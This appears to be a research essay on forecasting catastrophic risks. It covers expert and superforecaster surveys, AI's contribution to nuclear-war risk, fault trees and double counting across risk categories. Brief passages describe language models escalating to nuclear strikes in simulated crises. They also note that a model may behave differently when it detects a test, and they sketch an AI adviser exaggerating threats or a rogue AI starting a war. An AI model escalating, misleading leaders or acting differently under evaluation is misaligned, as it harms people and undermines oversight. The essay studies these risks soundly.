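Another problem arises when researchers ask experts about each step in a chain of events and multiply the medians. Beard and colleagues warn that the result can be very different from the group's median for the whole chain. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a dangerous technology will be developed, and the probability of disaster if it is. The first expert answers 80% and 1%, the second 2% and 40%, and the third 50% and 20%. The medians for the two steps are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. But the experts' overall forecasts are 0.8%, 0.8% and 10%,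 with a median of 0.8%. Analysts can avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the reward. For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others most accurately got the highest scores.

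Reciprocal scoring grades people on how well they predict their colleagues' forecasts, in the hope that predicting careful, well-informed colleagues will require studying the same evidence and arguments. It can reward effort and identify people who don't know what others think, but it cannot detect an error that everyone shares. For example, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Reciprocal scoring on that question would have given the best marks to people who predicted those two figures.

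Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that forecasters with higher scores tended to expect less danger. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 3% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% overall and 1.82% among their top scorers.

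Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say, so the scores don't show that the superforecasters' lower numbers are better. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-range risks, though these participants may still be right about AI.

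Answers about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. An expert who expects 25% of a panel to say that AI is advancing rapidly has not given a 25% probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, originally contained an error about such a question. The institute corrected it after critics explained the problem.

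### How accurate the forecasts have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
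|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants did not underestimate progress in every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

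Errors in predicting AI progress can distort estimates of how much AI adds to other risks. Anyone who forecasts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Forecasters who underestimate AI will probably underestimate the risk too, even if they understand epidemics perfectly. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem because the question specifies what AI can do.

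Individual participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that existing trends will continue. Both rules do well when most questions concern slow trends or unlikely events that don't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

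The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants' short-range forecasts were and how likely they thought catastrophes were. It had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust.

With so few questions, a track record could not have shown which forecasters were right anyway. Suppose one forecaster gives each instance of a rare type of event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The chance that none of 38 independent events will happen is 68% if the first is right and 96% if the second is. About 300 questions would have to pass with no event before 1% looked implausible, and the history of catastrophes provides far fewer.

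There is some evidence that experts can forecast further ahead, at least for slow changes with known causes. Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose events that were neither very rare nor very common, and they acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule.

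The study also discusses common mistakes in turning annual risks into cumulative ones. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century if the years are independent, but some people add the annual figures and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. The same people can therefore seem to have very different levels of concern depending on whether a survey question covers a single year or the period to 2100.

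### From 5% to one in 15 million

The strongest reason to doubt small probabilities comes from a survey of college graduates that ran alongside the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' and experts' figures. The researchers then gave people from the same sample a list of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell 750,000-fold, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

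Both the list and the format were new, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The answers may also reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Percentages can instead push estimates too high, because people rarely use them for anything smaller than 1%. Karger recalled a reporter asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan called herself an optimist and put it at about 15%.

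Neither of the graduates' medians deserves much trust. It is less clear how much the problem affects specialists, because as of 2024 researchers had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts, who are more used to thinking about small probabilities and often have settled views. Even a much smaller effect than the one seen in graduates would matter. If a new format divided every forecast in the first epidemic survey by ten, the relative risk would still be 5, but the risk difference would fall from 1.2 percentage points to 0.12.

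Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequency they already know, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. Early results from one such project, with a few hundred participants, suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. Using those formats could improve surveys about catastrophes, although a person who estimates lightning deaths well may still know little about AI.

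### Why conditional forecasts are harder to check

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If AI never enables half of all novices to make influenza virus, nobody will find out whether 1.25% was a good estimate of the annual risk in that case. Even when the condition is met, one outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. AI has already matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, so the forecast of 1.5% for 2028 can be scored. If no large epidemic occurs that year, a forecaster who said 1.5% will have given that outcome a 98.5% chance and one who said 0.3% will have given it 99.7%, so the evidence will favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.01.

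People may also imagine different things when they accept the same condition. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90% respectively, that by then AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. If all the risk comes from worlds with such AI, the worried group's estimates work out to about a 28% chance of extinction in those worlds, and the sceptics' to about 0.1%. Karger suggested that the groups might have been picturing very different levels of ability despite agreeing on a definition.

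These participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, so lack of time does not fully explain their disagreement. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best one they found was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Small differences in wording can make a conditional forecast hard to interpret. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' from 2% to 6%. But the lower figures are for extinction caused by AI, whereas the conditional question asked about human extinction without specifying a cause. Without the assumption, the tournament's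 medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields. The assumption may have made people more worried about AI, or may have made no difference to their overall forecast.

Researchers can at least check whether people's forecasts are consistent over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round of the LEAP survey, the first to repeat a question from the initial round in 2025. Researchers could ask a panel like this how a particular advance in AI would change its members' overall forecasts and, once the advance happened, check whether those forecasts changed as the members had predicted.

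## AI's contribution to nuclear war and great-power conflict

Estimates of AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war depend almost entirely on judgement, because the effect cannot be tested by experiment. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk. In it, 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters estimated how likely it was that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. A sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%.

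The experts disagreed more than these medians suggest. The middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Most worked in universities and think tanks, and the survey was offered only in English. Five came from Russia and one from China, which is a weakness in a study of wars those countries might fight.

An article version has the same two medians, according to the abstract in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. The abstract ranks a crisis communication system as the most promising policy and does not mention AI.

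Williams and colleagues also asked about events that might happen before 2030, and how each would change the forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. These are the medians for the main ones:

| Event before 2030 | Chance (experts) | Change in forecast (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Change in forecast (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 times | 0.5% | 6.7 times |
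| Nuclear launch in response to a false alarm | 1.3% | 3 times | 0.1% | 3 times |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | no change | 0.05% | no change |
| More than 500 deaths in a year of fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 times | 1.8% | 2.8 times |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times | 19% | 1.9 times |
| Non-state group acquires a nuclear weapon | 1% | 2 times | 0.3% | 1.8 times |
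| Iran acquires a nuclear weapon | 25% | 1.5 times | 30% | 1.2 times |

Like the conditional forecasts of epidemics, these multipliers reflect what people would learn from an event as well as what it would cause. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, would show that China's leaders were more willing to take risks than many people had thought. The possibility of an accidental explosion left the median forecast unchanged, partly because participants disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. Roughly 15% would have lowered their forecasts, and some of them argued that the shock would push governments to make their weapons safer.

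None of these events is about AI, although AI could make several of them more likely.

### What the survey reveals about AI

The most direct evidence comes from a policy question. Participants considered an agreement between the US, Russia, China, Britain and France on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the weapons. The five countries would jointly develop a method for assessing the risks of using AI in these systems, considering factors such as error rates and how much the AI does without supervision. They would then suspend only the uses they judged high-risk and start talks about AI-enabled cyberattacks on command systems. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel would not take part.

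The median expert thought this would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought it would do so by 7%. Experts expected about the same benefit from having every nuclear-armed state review its own safeguards against mistaken launches, and slightly more (a 25% reduction) from a secure crisis communications network.

Multiplying a 5% risk by 0.8 would lower it to 4%, a fall of 1 percentage point. The experts' median estimate of the fall was only 0.5 points, because the expert with the median ratio isn't necessarily the one with the median forecast. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.04 points.

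For this question, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what the policy would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the five countries. That makes the answers more useful than the multipliers in the table above. Even so, it would be a mistake to conclude that AI accounts for 20% of nuclear risk. The agreement would leave some dangerous uses of AI in place, in which case AI's share is larger than 20%. But regular talks between the five governments might also prevent wars that have nothing to do with AI, which would make AI's share smaller. The share of nuclear risk due to AI in command systems depends on how important each effect is:

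| Assumption about the agreement | AI's share (experts) | AI's share (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| It removes all of the AI risk and does nothing else | 20% | 7% |
| It removes half of the AI risk and does nothing else | 40% | 14% |
| It removes all of the AI risk, but half of its benefit comes from better relations | 10% | 3.5% |

The survey provides no way of choosing between these rows. A smaller complication is that experts gave the agreement a 20% chance of being adopted by a slightly later deadline, so their overall forecasts presumably already allowed for it. Compared with a world with no agreement, the reduction would be about 24%.

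In the published results, no participant expected the agreement to increase the risk. Williams and colleagues treated any answer that it would as a mistake unless the participant's written explanation supported it, and deleted the ones they could not correct. This was reasonable, since people do make errors in long surveys. But a suspension could also stop states from using AI that catches false alarms, so some deleted answers may have been sincere.

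The experts probably thought that several of the six general policies in the survey would prevent some of the same wars. Multiplying their median estimates for each policy, which assumes the effects are independent, leaves about 35% of the original risk, but their median answer for all six together was that 50% would remain. The superforecasters' answers show no such overlap. Multiplying their estimates leaves 64% of the risk, and they answered 58% when asked directly about all six.

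Another question was about missile submarines, which states rely on to survive a first strike and retaliate. Participants considered a scenario in which, by 2030, a panel of experts agreed that better detection had made the American, Russian or Chinese fleet significantly less reliable for retaliation. This scenario did not change the median forecast in either group.

That result is easy to overinterpret. Many participants did expect some effect, but they disagreed on whether the risk would rise or fall. The question did not attribute the better detection to AI or specify which of the three countries had lost its advantage. It also left out missiles on lorries, which AI-assisted satellite surveillance might find. The experts also had no settled view of the technology to rely on. The survey's background notes included an Australian assessment that the oceans would probably become transparent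 by the 2050s, and an American analyst's opinion that fears for US submarines were exaggerated.

Aird and Aldred reached a different ranking in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*. They rated better detection of nuclear forces "medium/high" in importance, above the use of AI in command systems, which they rated "medium". These are quick guesses by two people who mostly set aside ways a technology might reduce risk. They also considered how destructive a war would be, not only how likely. Still, this difference is a reason not to treat the survey's zero as settled.

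Two further questions bear on AI less directly. In one, forecasters assumed that nuclear and conventional forces had become more entangled, for example by sharing command systems, which raised their forecasts slightly. In the other, they assumed that all eight states that admit to having nuclear weapons had declared that humans would remain in control of launches. Britain, France and the US had already made a joint statement that would count as such a declaration. A declaration would not prove that a government had kept AI out of launch decisions, and forecasters might find it reassuring mainly as a sign of better relations.

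### Four routes to an inadvertent war

Williams and colleagues took their definitions of nuclear incidents from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, who analysed the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. In an inadvertent war, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. Each part of this definition can become an input to an AND gate in a fault tree, because an inadvertent war requires a false warning, leaders who believe it, and a launch before anyone discovers the mistake.

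AI could affect this tree in at least four ways.

The first is faulty warning. An AI system that analyses satellite and radar data might mistake something harmless for missiles. Developers can't train it on real nuclear attacks with modern missiles, because there have been none, and an officer may struggle to work out why it raised the alarm. But a good system could compare data from many sensors at once and dismiss false alarms that would have fooled a person.

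AI could also affect how long leaders have to decide. Faster analysis could give them a few more minutes to think. But if both sides use AI to plan and fight faster, each may feel that it has to respond sooner. Leaders with ten minutes to decide could act on a mistake that takes fifteen minutes to find.

AI could also threaten hidden nuclear forces. A government that fears losing them may think it more dangerous to wait and see whether a warning is real than to fire. The same fear might persuade it to strike first even without a false alarm. That would be a deliberate war, so it belongs on a separate branch, joined to this one by an OR gate.

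Finally, an AI adviser could recommend escalation or exaggerate how likely a rival is to attack. Leaders act on such estimates. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites Bob Woodward's account of a 2022 US intelligence assessment that gave a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops in Kherson. The fear of nuclear use apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against it. A badly wrong figure from an AI system could influence policy just as much in a similar crisis.

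Here is the tree with invented numbers. For simplicity, it assumes that leaders would only believe a false warning during a crisis.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | How AI might raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false warnings per year | 0.3 | 0.45 | Faulty warning |
| Chance that a false warning comes during a crisis | 5% | 7.5% | Advice that creates or prolongs crises |
| Chance that leaders believe it | 2% | 3% | Misplaced trust in AI, or advice that exaggerates the threat |
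| Chance that they launch before finding the mistake | 30% | 45% | Less time, or threatened forces |
| Annual chance of an inadvertent launch | 0.009% | 0.046% | |

If AI increased each of the four inputs by half, the annual chance would be five times as large. But if AI halved the number of false warnings and increased the other three inputs by half, the annual chance would be 0.015%, less than twice the original. If it halved the false warnings and changed nothing else, the risk would fall by half. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on inputs that nobody outside the military can measure well.

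History gives only a rough idea of the first input. Williams and colleagues gave their forecasters several published lists of nuclear close calls, most of which imply one every two to four years. The strictest list includes only cases where a government very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, and it implies one every 24 years. Many of the incidents in the longer lists were not false warnings of an attack.

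The inputs are also unlikely to be independent. A single AI system might raise a false alarm, assess how reliable the alarm is and advise on the response. An officer who checked the alarm against the system's assessment would then be consulting the same source twice. Exercises and troop movements during a crisis may also produce more false warnings when leaders are most inclined to believe them.

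The tree may help explain why experts expected more from the AI agreement than superforecasters did. Experts put the chance of a launch in response to a false alarm at 1.3%, and of a deliberate attack at 1%. Superforecasters put them at 0.1% and 0.5%. Rules about AI in command systems would mainly prevent mistakes, so people who think leaders rarely launch because of a false alarm should expect the rules to achieve less.

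### Why simulated crises do not give a probability of war

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of rival countries in simulated crises, and counted how often the models escalate. This rate should not be treated as the chance that AI would start a war, because each simulation begins with a crisis already under way, and the designer decides how bad it is and which actions are available. For example, models will launch more nuclear strikes when a strike is one of ten listed options than when they have to propose one unprompted.

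Suppose a model chooses a nuclear strike in 30% of simulated crises. If a real crisis that severe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and there is a 2% chance that a leader would consult such a model and follow its advice, the annual probability of a strike by this route is 0.006%. This figure overstates the risk AI adds, since some of those leaders would have ordered a strike anyway. Running the simulation a thousand more times would make the 30% more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty in the other two numbers.

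The model may also behave differently in a real crisis. In the exercise, it might escalate because it treats the scenario as fiction, where a nuclear exchange makes for a dramatic ending, or it might be more cautious because it has detected a test. A small change to the instructions or a new version of the model could also alter the results.

Simulations are better suited to comparisons. If the same model escalates twice as often with a short deadline, or when its side's submarines are exposed, that is some evidence that those conditions are dangerous. Researchers can also give people the same scenario with and without an AI adviser. This comes closer to measuring how much risk AI adds, although the participants know that their decisions won't kill anyone.

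### Forecasts of adoption and escalation

How much AI adds to nuclear risk also depends on whether governments put it into their command systems. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) estimated how likely the US and China were to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, worked on the project with Metaculus, a forecasting website, which provided forecasters who had excellent track records. The paper came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so its estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

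The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US would make neural networks (the technology behind modern AI) an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028, and that the public would know about it by 2038. For China they gave 15%. The qualifying uses included choosing targets, planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals. The forecasters thought limited uses were more likely, with conventional software running alongside as a check. An independent check would reduce the danger of relying on a single AI system.

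These figures are lower than the chance of adoption itself because governments keep such things secret. One forecaster gave the US a 60% chance of adoption and a 35% chance that adoption would become public, for a combined probability of 21%. For China, the same forecaster's figures were 70% and 15%, or about 11% combined. The forecasters generally thought China was more likely than the US to adopt neural networks, but their published figure for China is lower.

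AI's attributable share of the risk of nuclear war depends heavily on how much adoption would change that risk, which nobody in the project estimated. If the chance of adoption is 60%, AI's share would be about 6% if adoption made nuclear war 10% more likely, and 23% if adoption made it 50% more likely.

The Metaculus forecasters also gave a 19% chance of an air or sea incident between the US and China causing military casualties before 2028. They reasoned that technology could reduce the risk, because shooting down a drone does not kill a pilot and better long-distance tracking might allow ships and aircraft to stay further apart.

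Kwong and colleagues studied how conflicts might escalate after the first deaths. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, held three workshops on possible US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. They read scenarios set in 2029 that each began with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of escalation from one threshold to the next. The thresholds included 100 more deaths, the other country putting its nuclear forces on alert, that country using a nuclear weapon in the region, and the US using one. Participants could add a path that skipped a threshold if they thought it mattered.

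Kwong and colleagues found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in the answers. They attribute this mainly to real disagreements about how conflicts escalate, and less to the forecasting method. An earlier example of such disagreement came in March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

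If one group estimated the risk with AI and a different group estimated it without, comparing their answers would not reveal an effect as small as the 20% from the AI agreement. Asking each person for both estimates might reveal it. The workshops were not designed to isolate AI's effect, but researchers could adapt the method by giving participants the same crisis twice and changing only the AI systems available to each side.

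Participants in the discussions listed perceived threats to a country's nuclear forces among the reasons for putting them on alert, and AI-assisted detection might create such perceptions. They also thought that first use would most likely be a test or demonstration, and that the US would probably not respond with a nuclear detonation. So even if AI made the first nuclear use much more likely, the probability of 10 million deaths might rise by much less.

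### From AI to war, and from war to other hazards

There appears to be no published estimate of how much AI changes the chance of war between great powers. The surveys estimate only the chance of particular conflicts and the effect of those conflicts on nuclear risk. An analyst can only assume a value for AI's effect on the chance of conflict and work out what it would imply.

Take the possible invasion of Taiwan. The median expert's overall forecast of a nuclear catastrophe was 5%, and an invasion would multiply it by 2.3, to 11.5%. With a 25% chance of invasion, the risk without one has to be about 2.8% for the overall forecast to come to 5%. Now suppose that AI raises the chance of invasion from 25% to 30%, perhaps because Chinese leaders expect AI-guided drones to give them a quick victory. The overall risk becomes:

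0.30 × 11.5% + 0.70 × 2.8% ≈ 5.4%

The chance of an invasion of Taiwan has risen by a fifth, but the nuclear risk has risen by only about 9%, because much of that risk has nothing to do with Taiwan. With the superforecasters' medians, the same proportional change would raise the nuclear risk by about 4%. Both figures are probably too high, because they include risk that an invasion would reveal but not cause. Only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers about the effect of an invasion.

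War would also increase the risks from biological weapons and from AI itself. Ord estimated that great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk over a century, a figure meant to cover all such effects. If AI increased the danger of war by a tenth, and the resulting existential risk grew in proportion, AI would add about 0.17 percentage points through its effect on war.

New weapons make the chain more complicated, because AI may help to invent them as well as making war more likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some very destructive new weapon appears this century, and a 30% chance of a great-power war. States would use the weapon with a probability of 40% if there is a war and 10% if there isn't, perhaps by accident. Each case of use has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is:

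0.60 × (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) × 0.05 = 0.57%

The risk rises to about 0.60% if AI makes war a tenth more likely, and to about 0.63% if AI instead makes the weapon a tenth more likely to appear. Helping to invent the weapon adds about twice as much risk because the weapon is dangerous in peacetime too. A study that covered only AI's effect on the chance of war would leave out this contribution, as well as any new defences that AI helped to develop.

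The chain can turn back on itself. If AI makes war seem more likely, governments have more reason to speed up military AI, and their rivals then have more to fear. The war does not have to happen for this to begin. Suppose that AI directly adds 2 percentage points to the chance of war, and that every extra point leads governments to speed up AI enough to add another 0.3 points. The increase is then 2 + 0.6 + 0.18 and so on, which comes to about 2.9 points. In general:

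total increase = direct increase ÷ (1 − feedback)

With a feedback of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the same 2 points would grow to 10. At 1 or above, the formula fails because each round is at least as large as the one before. In reality, something would stop the growth, such as a shortage of money or computer chips, or leaders becoming frightened enough to negotiate. The feedback can also be negative, since fear of nuclear war has led to arms control agreements as well as larger arsenals.

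The same rush would also make AI more dangerous, because developers would have less time for testing. If the risk from uncontrolled AI this century is 10%, as Ord estimated, a rush that raised it by a tenth would add one percentage point, compared with 0.17 points in the earlier calculation, which assumed a tenth more danger of war. AI's effect on relations between states could therefore add the most risk by putting pressure on AI developers, even if no war breaks out.

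An analyst can represent this loop in a Bayesian network by dividing time into steps, so that AI in one year affects tension in the next, and tension affects AI in the year after. Each step requires an estimate of how governments will react to each other, and there are no survey results for most of these reactions.

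## Adding separate risks into a total without counting twice

The science graduate's epidemic belongs on two lists of risks, and some catastrophes belong on three. If Chinese leaders invaded Taiwan because they trusted AI-guided drones to win quickly, and the war turned nuclear, the same deaths could appear in studies of AI risk, nuclear risk and great-power war.

The rules forecasters work under allow this. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe counted as nuclear if it would have been "extremely unlikely to occur 'but for' the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons" in the year before it. Courts use the same but-for test. Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* gives the example of a driver who speeds through a red light and hits a pedestrian, who would not have been hurt but for the speeding. The tournament's rule for extinction caused by AI, which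 McCaslin and colleagues also used, replaces nuclear weapons with AI and keeps the one-year limit.

The graduate's epidemic passes both tests. It needed the pathogen, and in Righetti's model of lone attackers, AI makes a graduate 11 times as likely to succeed in making the virus.

The but-for test misses smaller contributions. In Righetti's model, AI doubles the number of epidemics that trained biologists cause, but none of those epidemics would have been extremely unlikely without it, so none counts as an AI catastrophe. The test also attributes to AI all the epidemics that less skilled attackers cause, including the few that would have happened anyway. These two errors nearly cancel in this model, where the test attributes 0.90 percentage points of the annual risk to AI and removing AI would lower the risk by 0.98 points. There is no reason to expect such a close match in other models.

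The one-year limit matters most for great-power conflict. If an AI arms race sours relations between two countries for a decade and they then go to war over something else, AI's involvement may have come too early to count.

The test can also leave a catastrophe out of every category. Suppose an AI system and a faulty radar raise false alarms at the same moment, and either alarm alone would have caused a launch. Removing one would not have prevented the war, so neither passes the test. Weigand (2019) describes in the *Western New England Law Review* how courts have increasingly turned to a looser test for cases with several causes, which asks whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Both alarms would pass this test, but it does not prevent double counting, because a harm can have several substantial factors.

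The size of the error is easiest to see with invented numbers. Here are the chances that the first catastrophe of the century is of each kind:

| First catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI system acting on its own | 2% |
| An epidemic that did not need AI | 1% |
| An epidemic that needed AI | 1% |
| A nuclear war that did not need AI | 3% |
| A nuclear war that needed AI | 1% |
| Any of these | 8% |

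Under the but-for test, AI gets 4%, pathogens get 2% and nuclear weapons get 4%. These add up to 10%, which is 2 percentage points too high, because the epidemic and the nuclear war that needed AI are each counted twice.

### Shares that added up to 132%

Metaculus has a set of questions, called the Ragnarök series, about a catastrophe that reduces the human population by at least 10% within five years. For each of several causes, it asks how likely that cause is to be responsible if such a catastrophe happens. In one tally, the answers were:

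| Cause | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|
| AI failure | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology | 27% |
| Something else | 21% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Sum | 132% |

If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 132%, possibly because forecasters counted some catastrophes under two headings. The person who made the tally guessed that about half of the biotechnology share, or roughly 15 points, would also count as AI. But that would make almost half of the AI share biological, which the same person found suspiciously high. If all 32 extra points were overlaps with AI, only 2 points would remain for catastrophes that AI causes alone.

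The other explanation is that different people answered each question, so the answers need not be consistent with each other. Someone who worries about nanotechnology is probably more likely to answer the question about it.

The second explanation seems better. The AI question is about a "failure mode" of AI, and a system that helps a terrorist as instructed has not clearly failed. Many forecasters would therefore have left AI-assisted epidemics out of the AI share, which makes the 132% weak evidence about how much AI and biological risks overlap. Better evidence would come from asking one group all seven questions and then asking which catastrophes they had counted more than once.

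### The tournament's total was higher than its parts

The 2022 tournament came closer to this, because the superforecasters answered questions about each main cause and also a separate question about the total. Hadshar reports these medians for 2100:

| Cause | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
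| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The separate risks add up to less than the total, although double counting should make them add up to more. The forecasters' AI scenarios did overlap with other hazards. In explaining why they worried about AI, several teams mentioned a pathogen made or released by an AI system, and others mentioned nuclear war. One team imagined a self-improving military computer virus that passes a test in which it has to start a nuclear war, then decides to prove itself by starting a real one. That war would count under both AI and nuclear weapons.

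The total also includes causes that the table leaves out, such as a war fought without nuclear weapons. If the medians behaved like one person's forecasts, they would fit this equation:

total = sum of the listed causes − overlap + unlisted causes

For catastrophe, the risk from unlisted causes must exceed the overlap by 1.07 percentage points. If unlisted causes made up a fifth of the 9.05% total, or about 1.8 points, the overlap would be about 0.7 points. The low sum therefore does not show that the overlap is zero.

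A sum can also exceed the total risk because two separate catastrophes could happen in the same century, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered epidemic in 2060. At these probabilities, the difference is small. If the four risks were independent, correcting for this overlap would lower the figure from 7.98% to 7.78%.

The extinction figures are much less consistent with each other. The medians for the listed causes add up to less than half of the median for the total. This is more likely because the medians of separate forecasts need not sum to the median of the total than because most of the risk comes from something the tournament did not ask about.

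### Why medians need not add up

Adding up a group's median estimates for each cause can give a very different figure from the group's median total. Suppose three forecasters each give a total risk of 11%. The first assigns 9% to AI and 1% each to nuclear weapons and pathogens. The second assigns 9% to nuclear weapons and the third assigns 9% to pathogens, with 1% for each of the other causes. The median for every cause is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%, even though all three forecasters put the total at 11%.

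The medians can also add up to more than the forecasters' own totals. If each forecaster instead gives 1% to a different cause and 5% to each of the other two, everyone's total is still 11%, but the medians add up to 15%, even though nobody in either group has counted anything twice.

These examples are extreme because the forecasters disagree about which danger is worst. If their order from least to most worried were the same on every question, with the person most worried about AI also most worried about nuclear war and pathogens, the medians would add up exactly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated. This should have made the gap smaller than in the examples, but only a perfect correlation would remove it.

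The answers also varied widely, which makes the gap harder to predict. Superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the highest answer in the first stage was 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone would add about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, about 2,500 times the median.

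The 1.8% for pathogens is itself the sum of two medians, 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones.

Experts' figures are even less suitable for adding. The median expert across all of the tournament's fields put the total risk at 20%, while the median AI expert put the risk from AI at 12%. Because these figures come from different sets of experts, the 8-point difference between them isn't an estimate of the risk from everything else.

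Means add up if the same people answer every question, but a few very high answers can dominate them. The safest method is to add up each forecaster's answers and compare the sum with their estimate of the total risk before taking medians. If the sum is higher than that estimate, the forecaster has either counted something twice or made a mistake, and the organisers can ask which.

### Shares of nuclear risk above 100%

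Attributable shares are even less suitable for adding than probabilities are. The survey of nuclear experts did not include any, but its medians are enough to calculate them. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which experts gave a 25% chance and a multiplier of 2.3, the share is:

0.25 × (2.3 − 1) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 43%

The same calculation can be done for Iran's acquisition of a nuclear weapon and for six armed conflicts that the survey asked about:

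| Event before 2030 | Attributable share of the risk |
|---|---|
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 43% |
| Iran acquires a nuclear weapon | 17% |
| Fighting between Russia and the US | 11% |
| The other five armed conflicts | 22%, 10%, 9%, 5% and 3% |
| Sum | 120% |

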